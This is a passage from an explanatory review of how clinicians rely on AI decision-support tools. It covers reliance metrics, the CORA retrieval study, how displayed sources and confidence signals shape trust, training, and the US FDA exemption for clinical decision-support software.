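Clinicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers told the dermatologists that the AI was about 80% accurate. The table shows which cases count towards RAIR and RSR.

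| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

The dermatologists kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong (RSR 86%), but they switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right (RAIR 10%). They kept a wrong answer despite right advice about 15 times as often as they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, although the AI was right in 79% of cases. Making these doctors more sceptical of the AI would probably have done more harm than good.

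The low RAIR partly reflects how the researchers scored the answers. A rating for a malignant lesion counted as right only if it was above 60 out of 100, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 50 after seeing the AI's rating of 80 was still wrong. Küper and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, which doesn't depend on this cut-off:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (AI rating − first rating)

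In this example it is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.5. The dermatologists' actual average was about 0.1, so they made little use of the advice.

Dermatologists who trusted the system more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. More experienced dermatologists tended slightly toward the opposite pattern. In this experiment, experience seems to have made doctors less willing to accept advice in general, rather than better at telling right advice from wrong. By contrast, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted more wrong suggestions without losing accuracy when the suggestions were right.

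Experienced doctors were also more reluctant to accept AI advice in two studies of endoscopic images. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of an oesophageal disorder, examiners disregarded correct advice in nearly 16% of cases. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents.

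The ear study also shows how much reliance varies between tasks. Its counts imply an RSR of at most 72% and a RAIR of at least 84%, compared with a RAIR of 10% among the dermatologists. With the AI's advice, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. Differences in the AI's accuracy, the difficulty of the images and how the researchers recorded answers could all contribute to the gap between the RAIRs, so neither should be taken as typical of doctors.

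Under-reliance may also explain why access to a good model doesn't always improve written diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have gained so little from the model because they rejected some of its right answers, but they may also have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

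## What displayed sources do to clinicians' reliance

A source shown beneath wrong advice can help a doctor catch the mistake or make the advice more convincing. The most direct evidence comes from Chanda and colleagues, who compared physicians' decisions about skin disease before and after the physicians saw a retrieval tool's answer and its sources.

### The CORA tool

The tool, CORA, searches 72 European guidelines on skin diseases, a standard textbook and 7,936 published case reports. A language model plans the search, splits some questions into two or three smaller ones, and retrieves 50 candidate passages. If it classifies them as insufficient, it searches again, up to three rounds in total. A reranker picks the ten best passages, and a second model uses them to answer the question.

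Chanda and colleagues first tested CORA without physicians, using five answering models. One test set had multiple-choice exam questions. The other had open-ended questions based on case reports published from 2025 onwards, after the training data of all five models ended.

| Answering model | Gain from CORA on exam questions (points) | Right on new cases without retrieval | Right on new cases with CORA |
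|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 55.1% | 65.0% |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 | 51.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 46.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 37.5% | 60.2% |

Retrieval helped more with the new cases, which the models could not have memorised. It also helped weaker models more, as it did in several of the earlier tests. GPT-5 already got 92.7% of the exam questions right, so it had little to gain there.

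These gains apply only to questions for which CORA classified its evidence as sufficient (2,207 of 4,855 exam questions and 437 of 998 case questions). The questions given to the physicians came from those 2,207 exam questions. Doctors would also ask questions for which CORA's evidence is insufficient, so the physicians probably saw better sources than they would get for their own questions.

### 46 physicians and 736 decisions

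The physicians all worked in dermatology, in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Llama 4 generated CORA's answers, because a hospital can run that model on its own computers. Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions, in three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and its cited sources, and rated each source as supporting that answer or not.
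3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it.

CORA gave its chosen option without a written rationale, so the sources were the only support for it. A program highlighted the relevant sentences in each source. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and the physicians never learned which ones.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong.

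The paper doesn't break down physicians' answer changes by whether CORA was right, so this breakdown is calculated from its counts. All 110 corrections came when CORA was right, but only 17 of the 23 harmful changes came when it was wrong. In the other six, CORA and the physician had both picked the right answer before the physician switched to a wrong one. The counts don't show why. A few physicians may have clicked the wrong option, or something in the sources may have made them doubt a right answer. Attributing all 23 harmful changes to wrong advice would overstate its effect by about a third.

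By the same arithmetic, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians with CORA therefore did worse than CORA alone, just as physicians with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

### Decisions with and without apparent support

Results differed greatly between decisions in which the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer and those in which the physician saw no support, but the averages don't show this. The table covers decisions in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

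| Physician's view of the sources | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The two columns are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Physicians who saw support gave up a wrong answer in 77% of cases and a right one in 65%, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Those who saw no support were more discriminating, giving up a wrong answer in 34% of cases and a right one in 8%. This difference isn't visible in the bottom row, where physicians followed most of the good advice and resisted most of the bad. Chanda and colleagues call the problem grounding miscalibration, meaning that perceived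 support doesn't reliably match whether the answer is correct.

Following advice that appeared well supported was still sensible on average. A physician who disagrees with CORA can't tell which column of the table she is in. When physicians saw support and one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions. If they had always switched to CORA's answer, they would have got 121 right instead of 101. Even when they saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in 40.

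These physicians would have been more accurate on average if they had deferred more. But the 15 right answers of their own that they abandoned may matter more for safety, depending on the harm each error would do. No rule about how much to defer can fix both problems. It would help more if wrong answers looked unsupported, but the paper's percentages imply that physicians saw support for 46 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, as well as for 81% of its right ones.

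### Whether the sources changed their minds

The study didn't randomize physicians' impressions of support, so it can't establish that convincing sources made them abandon their correct answers. The physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer.

Physicians may therefore have rated the source as supportive because they were already persuaded by the answer. Suppose a doctor first chooses warfarin for the patient with the mechanical valve and then sees that the tool recommends apixaban. If the tool's answer alone makes her think she is out of date, she will read recommendation 1.6.3 more generously and rate it as supportive. If she is certain about the valve, she will notice that recommendation 1.6.3 doesn't cover it. Physicians saw a reminder above every rating to judge support separately from correctness, but people can't always do that.

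Uncertainty could also explain the link between accepting a source as sufficient and changing an answer, because a physician who is unsure about a hard question may be quicker to do both. The procedure may have strengthened that link, since a physician who had just clicked "Supports" might have felt inconsistent if she then kept a different answer.

Another possibility is that some answers scored as wrong were correct. The questions came from existing exam collections, and an answer key can be out of date. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer, but this holds only if the key is right. A physician who followed a current guideline that contradicted an outdated key would be counted as over-relying.

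The study's most serious gap is that no group saw CORA's answers without sources. Overall, when CORA was wrong, physicians kept their right answer 65% of the time. If they would have done so equally often without sources, the sources did no net harm and only separated the cases in which physicians felt persuaded from those in which they didn't. If they would have kept it 90% of the time, the sources lowered the rate by 25 percentage points. Nothing in the study makes either possibility more likely. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists who received wrong advice without sources kept 86% of their right answers, but they were rating images and made little use of any advice, so the two figures aren't comparable.

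The same gap makes the benefit uncertain too, because physicians might have corrected some of the 110 answers just by thinking again or looking the question up in a textbook.

The crucial cell also contains only 23 decisions. Its 95% interval is 17% to 53%, compared with 79% to 100% for the decisions without apparent support. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

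### An experiment that could settle it

Chanda and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of its sources independently. Physicians would be randomly assigned to see right or wrong advice with sources that support it, match only its topic, or contradict it, or with no sources. The table shows how this might look for the patient with the mechanical valve.

| Sources shown | Advice is "warfarin" (right) | Advice is "apixaban" (wrong) |
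|---|---|---|
| Support the advice | US sentence recommending warfarin for mechanical valves | Invented passage recommending apixaban for mechanical valves |
| Match the topic only | Passage on how often to test patients who take warfarin | Recommendation 1.6.3 |
| Contradict the advice | Invented passage advising against warfarin | US sentence recommending warfarin for mechanical valves |
| None | No text | No text |

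Two comparisons would answer the main questions:

harm from on-topic sources = RSR with no sources − RSR with on-topic sources

benefit from supporting sources = RAIR with supporting sources − RAIR with no sources

Researchers would randomly assign the sources each physician saw, so neither the physician's confidence nor the difficulty of the question could explain a difference in reliance. Physicians should rate the sources only after giving their final answer, so that rating can't affect the decision. Alternatively, only half of them should rate the sources, to show whether rating affects the decision. The conditions with invented passages would show how far a fabricated source can mislead physicians, and the researchers would have to tell them afterwards that some passages were invented.

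The experiment would need to be larger than the CORA study, but not impossibly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 65% to 50%, researchers would need about 170 decisions per condition in which the physician was initially right and the advice was wrong. Only one in 15 decisions in the CORA study were of this kind. If half of the advice were wrong and physicians again got 71% right alone, about 35% of decisions would qualify. Four conditions would then take roughly 1,900 decisions, or 120 physicians answering 16 questions each, and somewhat more to allow for similarities between answers from the same physician. However, a tool that is wrong half the time is unlike a real one, and physicians might notice the errors and become more suspicious.

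### Sources and trust

Several experiments have randomly varied the sources shown, but most measured trust instead of decisions. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people recruited online to type in ten questions each on any subject. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations. Others saw one or five citations to web pages that were either relevant or picked at random from those for other people's questions. The relevant pages came from a Google search run after ChatGPT had answered, so even they did not influence the answer.

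People trusted answers significantly more when they had citations, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's abstract that even random citations raised trust. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, and the paper directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations people had checked. Trust averaged 7.55 for those checked answers and 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. But people who check citations tend to be suspicious already, so this result is weak evidence about the large majority who didn't check. A random citation seems likely to raise trust a little when nobody looks at it.

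Clinicians' trust also rises when a tool shows its sources. Adams, Marx and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings to AI treatment recommendations. One version of the tool split each recommendation into separate claims and linked each one to a guideline. The proportion of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, a much larger effect than more traditional explanations produced.

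This is the largest trial so far of showing sources to clinicians, and it found that the format of the evidence strongly affects their trust. Higher trust should help patients when the recommendation is right, but when it is wrong, that trust could remove the doubt that would have protected them.

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes a smaller randomised study in cancer care. Thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a retrieval tool that places references in the text and previews each source. UroBot scored 84% for how well the urologists could verify its sources, compared with 35% for ChatGPT, and they trusted UroBot more. UroBot's recommendations were also more often correct (73% compared with 50%), so the higher trust can't be attributed to the displayed sources alone. Part of UroBot's advantage was that 28% of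 ChatGPT's citations were out of date or didn't exist.

Clinicians can also gain confidence from evidence that they haven't absorbed. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians a simulated model's predictions for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with information about the model's quality. They rated the model more reliable after viewing this information, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed. If guideline passages work the same way, part of their effect on trust would come from their presence rather than their content.

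### Sources that contradict a wrong answer

Sources look more helpful in an experiment that measured what people did. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers randomly varied whether Theta explained its answer and whether it listed three web pages as sources. The table shows how often people's answers matched Theta's.

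| What Theta showed | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as a safety measure should. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 points when there was one, although this difference could be due to chance. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to clinical tools, because they nearly always explain their answers.

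This seems to contradict the CORA study, but differences in the sources could explain it. Theta's sources were real web pages and mostly accurate, so when Theta was wrong, they tended to contain the right answer. In free-text comments, 45 participants said they rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. In CORA's 23 crucial decisions, the physicians had read the sources and thought they supported the wrong answer. A source can expose an error only if it contains evidence against the answer, as the US sentence about mechanical valves does for "apixaban". Recommendation 1.6.3 contains no such evidence, so a doctor who reads it carefully will find only a reason to agree unless she already knows about the valve.

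People often give a wrong answer even when a source contradicts it. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had sources but opened none and 81% for those who had no sources. However, people chose whether to open sources, and those who did may already have been more careful.

The same paper includes interviews in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Some took a citation as an explanation of how the system had reached its answer, because it implied that the information came from that source. The tests of citation faithfulness show why this is unsafe. A reader who makes this mistake may also give the answer too much weight, since she will assume that the model used the document to produce it.

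Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people without special expertise to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Two evidence documents were on the same page, one click away. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and they named the evidence more often than anything else as the basis for their decision.

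The 36% is much lower than the 68% to 83% agreement with Theta's wrong answers, but the two aren't directly comparable because Theta's users had to pick one of two answers, while these participants could decline to decide. Every participant also had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. It does show that written explanations need not increase over-reliance when the evidence is available, since participants used wrong verdicts about equally often with a standard explanation (39%), an explanation of the system's uncertainty (32%) and no explanation (36%).

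In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested citations in a chatbot that analysed visits to a shopping website. When users pointed the mouse at a percentage in an answer, they saw which visits the chatbot had counted and how it had calculated the percentage. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate.

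These citations record the calculation that produced the claim, so they are faithful by design and show any mistake in the calculation. Readers can also check them in seconds. Clinical citations usually lack both properties. When a language model writes a recommendation from ten passages and its own memory, no such record exists, and readers can't see from the passage that an exclusion is missing. The participants also rated accuracy without having to act on the claims.

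### How often people open sources

People have to read a source before it can correct their mistakes. The CORA study required physicians to rate every source before they could continue, but people using a chatbot can ignore the links. How often people check sources varies widely between experiments.

| Experiment | How people checked | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Pointed the mouse at a number to see a web address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
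| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, online | Clicked a link to a website | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Same paper, thinking aloud with a researcher | Clicked a link to a website | 63.8% |
| Warren and colleagues | Clicked to reveal text on the same page | 64% of people opened both documents every time |

People varied widely around these averages. Of the 308 people who used Theta online, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could.

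Convenience explains only part of the variation, because people pointed a mouse least often even though it takes the least effort. They had less to gain from it, since a web address reveals little about whether an answer is right. The purpose of the task probably matters too. Warren and colleagues asked people to assess an AI system and changed their design to focus attention on it, while the people who typed in their own questions mainly wanted answers. In their review in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) note that people trying to complete a task seldom judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

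Explanations can also lead people to check fewer sources. Among the fact-checkers, 83% of those without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The explanations often quoted the evidence, so people may have felt they had already seen it. A clinical answer with several fluent paragraphs and a quotation could have the same effect.

A doctor in a clinic also wants an answer, and has less time than a paid study participant. There seems to be no published count of how often clinicians open the sources in the tools they use. The closest evidence is an NBC News report on OpenEvidence, a chat service for doctors. Most of the doctors NBC asked about the links said they opened them only when a result was unexpected, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. This is weak evidence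 of how often doctors open them, because people may misreport their own habits and NBC spoke to just over two dozen people, including hospital administrators and medical students, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. OpenEvidence could presumably give a better answer from its own records.

If doctors open a source when an answer surprises them, as they describe, the habit is reasonable but will tend to miss errors they share with the model. A doctor who remembers that the patient has a mechanical valve will be surprised by "apixaban" and open the source, but one who believes that DOACs have replaced warfarin will see the answer she expected and leave it unopened. In the CORA study, the physician's initial answer was also wrong in 44 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong. Whenever both had chosen the same wrong option, CORA's answer would not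 have surprised the physician.

### Questions outside a doctor's field

None of these experiments gave the same sources to specialists and to other doctors, so the effect of expertise on judging a source remains unmeasured. Specialists should judge sources better because they have more knowledge to weigh them against. However, the physicians in the CORA study, who were answering questions in their own field, kept only 8 of 23 right answers when they saw support for a wrong one. Theta's users, by design, knew almost nothing about the questions.

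The effect of displayed sources on reliance matters because doctors often ask about subjects outside their specialty. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports on a JAMA study of 271 million OpenEvidence queries from 952,008 clinicians. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. A French-language summary of the study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), puts the share of queries outside the doctor's own field at 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty. Doctors early in their careers used the service most.

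A doctor outside her field has fewer expectations that an answer could contradict, so she may have less reason to open a source, and she is less able to spot a missing exclusion if she does. The over-reliance measured in the CORA study could therefore underestimate the problem in everyday use. But she is also more likely to be wrong without the tool, so she has more to gain from following it. The JAMA study can't show which effect is larger, because it didn't measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. An editorial published with it warns that a reference doesn't guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

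### Names, journals and grades

Doctors who don't open a source can still judge it by its label. In the CORA study, Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the publisher's reputation. Warren and colleagues also hid the names of their sources, and their participants missed having them. Some tried to work out where a document came from, and some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

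Commercial tools do the opposite. OpenEvidence highlights references from leading journals, as its announcement *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains. It has since added EvidenceGrade, which grades each cited paper from A to D. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, an A means the evidence rests on rigorous systematic reviews, while a D can mean it comes only from laboratory or animal research.

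Such labels are useful, and a doctor is right to give more weight to a systematic review than to a study in mice. The labels could reduce over-reliance when the evidence is weak, but they may increase it when strong evidence doesn't fit the patient. For example, the trials behind the preference for DOACs are large and well conducted, so a paper that summarises them could deserve an A for its methods, even though those trials excluded people with mechanical valves. EvidenceGrade also accounts for relevance, but it is unclear whether it would detect such an exclusion.

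A respected name could affect physicians' decisions a lot or a little, and the proposed experiment could easily be extended to measure this. Half of the physicians would see recommendation 1.6.3 labelled as NICE guidance, and half would see the same words with no label. If RSR were lower in the first group, the name itself would have made wrong advice harder to resist.

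## Measures against over-reliance, and the rules that assume clinicians check

Developers can control when a doctor sees a tool's advice, what appears beside it, and what the doctor must do before accepting it. Researchers have tested some of these measures in trials with clinicians, while others are only proposals.

| Measure | How it should help | Evidence from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | Keeps the first judgement free of the AI's influence | Randomised trial without planted errors |
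| Confidence signals | Draw attention to doubtful advice | Randomised trial with planted errors |
| General warnings | Remind the doctor that the tool can be wrong | Not tested separately in these trials |
| Training | Teaches doctors to evaluate advice | Trials of trained physicians, with no untrained group |
| Specific checks before changing an answer | Make the doctor compare the advice with the patient | Proposal |
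| Labels on sources | Separate proof from a match of topic | Proposal |

### Answering before seeing the advice

A doctor who has already written "warfarin" for the patient with atrial fibrillation and a mechanical valve will notice that the tool's answer, "apixaban", conflicts with her choice. If she sees the tool's answer first, she may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

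Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and list and criticise the points on which the two differed. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised their answers. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases.

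| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between answering first and seeing the AI first could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Answering first therefore did not improve average performance and may have reduced it. This is unsurprising when the AI is usually right, because anchoring on it helps. The main reason to answer first is to guard against wrong advice, but the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether it does.

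Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. The score fell by only one point on a four-point scale in 11 of those 12 cases, and rose by two points or more in 29 of the 52.

When physicians answered first, their answers also evidently influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answer, compared with 3% when it had not. Developers could prevent this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, which is safer than telling it to ignore the answer.

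Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the gains, because Goh and colleagues had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. But the new trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, and only 8% of its physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Physicians who answered before consulting the AI also got a second look at each case, which might have improved some answers without any AI.

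Advice that comes late may also have less effect. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped physicians before they had formed hypotheses but helped little afterwards. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians did benefit from late advice, so this is not a general rule. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists also answered first, and they kept most of their right answers and most of their wrong ones. To find out whether the order matters for safety, researchers would have to plant errors in the advice and, in the same trial, randomise whether clinicians see it before or after answering.

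### Confidence signals

Doctors can use a confidence signal to decide which advice to check most closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal on 72 physicians, all trained to use language models. Each physician assessed six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

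The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues, which together made up the nudge, a change in presentation meant to steer behaviour without restricting it. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, intended as an anchor for the physician's expectations. The second was a percentage and a traffic light for the particular recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. A copy of the trial's registry record on the website Syfrah (2026) gives the rules for the light:

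- red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets
- orange if it is at or above that accuracy but below 100%
- green if it is 100%, with the standard warnings still in place

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the registry record, the final diagnosis was worth up to 18 points and most other items were worth one point each, so the score depended heavily on whether the physician reached the right diagnosis.

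The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract reports only this overall difference, which combines the cases with wrong advice and those with correct advice. If each physician completed all six cases, the two effects are related as follows:

overall gain = (gain with wrong advice + gain with correct advice) / 2

The nudge raised scores by 7.6 points overall, which is good evidence that it helped in this trial. It could have helped equally whether the advice was correct or wrong. It could also have made no difference on correct advice and raised scores by 15.2 points on wrong advice. Or it could have lowered scores by 4 points on correct advice, because physicians doubted good recommendations, and raised them by 19.2 points on wrong advice. The overall figure therefore doesn't establish that the nudge reduced automation bias without making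 physicians reject more correct advice.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues or show why they worked. The traffic light is a second opinion from three other models, so a physician who just followed it would have scored higher without examining any recommendation more carefully, and would be misled whenever the light was wrong. Adding a group that saw some misleading lights would show whether physicians were checking the advice or had only moved their trust from ChatGPT to the light.

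### Whether the signals would work in a clinic

The three models don't need an answer key to rate a recommendation, so a hospital could use these signals on real patients. This is an important advantage over feedback that does need one. How well the signals would work is less certain, for three reasons.

First, the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Other models have a good chance of spotting a mistake inserted into ChatGPT's text, but they may share the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. If all three models apply the general preference for DOACs and overlook the valve, they will give "apixaban" a high rating. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a related problem. Several models, especially open-weight and specialised medical ones, tried to diagnose nearly every X-ray and were often wrong with high confidence.

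Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. As an invented example, suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets is 90%. Two models rate "apixaban" at 100%, and the third, which accounts for the valve, rates it at 75%. The average is 92%, so the light is orange, as it would be for many correct answers. Showing the lowest rating and the reason for it would help this doctor more than showing the average.

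Finally, half of the advice in the trial was wrong, which makes a warning light look more reliable than it would be in practice. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 100 recommendations were wrong, 40 of the 45 red lights would be justified. If five were wrong, only four of the 13 or 14 red lights would be justified, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

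The accuracy anchor has a similar weakness. A model can be much more accurate on medical tests than on a particular doctor's questions, and a high test score could encourage the trust that the light is meant to moderate.

### Warnings and training

A general warning is the easiest measure to add, but it doesn't identify which advice is wrong. It could also do harm by making doctors more sceptical when they already ignore too much good advice, as the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study did. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the AI could make errors, so their trial can't show whether the reminder helped.

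Training should help more than a warning, because it can teach doctors what kinds of error to look for, but the evidence so far shows only that training isn't enough on its own. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite 20 hours of training. In the nudge trial, every physician had at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output, and the nudge still improved their scores. Neither trial had an untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

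Some medical schools are starting earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that AI support brings larger benefits when developers combine it with training or a collaborative way of working. But a course could improve either average performance or resistance to errors without improving the other.

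Training for tools that cite sources should probably focus on exclusions. Doctors already know that AI can be wrong. Practice with genuine passages that don't apply to the patient, such as recommendation 1.6.3, would be closer to catching the mistake they need to catch in real use.

### Checks and labels that remain proposals

A tool could require a check before a doctor replaces her own answer with its advice, but the check has to be specific. Physicians in the CORA study had to rate every source, and they still gave up most of their right answers when they thought a source supported a wrong one. Asking only whether a source supports the answer evidently makes it too easy to accept a source that is merely on topic.

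A better check might have the doctor name the patients the recommendation covers, then confirm that each of this patient's main conditions is compatible with it. For the patient with the valve, she would have to look in recommendation 1.6.3 for a statement about mechanical valves and would find none. Its absence should prompt her to look elsewhere, even if she has forgotten the exclusion. The check would take time, so a tool should require it only when the doctor is about to change her answer or when the wrong choice could cause serious harm.

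The tool could do part of this work by labelling each source passage as either establishing the advice for this patient or only covering the same topic. Recommendation 1.6.3 would be labelled as only covering the topic, and the US sentence on mechanical valves would be labelled as establishing the advice if the advice were warfarin. These labels would directly address the problem in the CORA study by separating two kinds of source that look alike to a busy reader.

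However, a program would have to assign the labels, and checking whether a passage fits a patient is harder than checking whether it names the right drug. Wrongly labeling recommendation 1.6.3 as proof could be worse than not labeling it, since the doctor would have even less reason to read the passage. Researchers should therefore test the labels with realistic errors, including wrong labels.

### The US exemption

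US law already relies on doctors checking the basis of a recommendation. The FDA, the agency that regulates medical devices in the United States, can treat software for diagnosis or treatment as a device. In 2016, however, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides, gives the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

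1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, which can include patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not "rely primarily" on them when deciding about an individual patient.

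A tool that answers doctors' questions from guidelines could meet the first three conditions fairly easily, so the fourth matters most here. It concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The statute doesn't require evidence that doctors review the basis for its answers in practice or catch errors when they do.

The FDA published its first final guidance on these conditions in 2022. Critics argued that it added requirements not in the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Commissioner Martin Makary presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation, and that the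 FDA did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency is also developing a new regulatory framework for AI.

These reasons deserve some weight. Doctors have long consulted textbooks and guidelines without an agency approving each page, and a lengthy review of every update could leave them with an outdated tool. The exemption also gives developers a reason to display sources, and a recommendation with sources is better for doctors than one they can't check at all.

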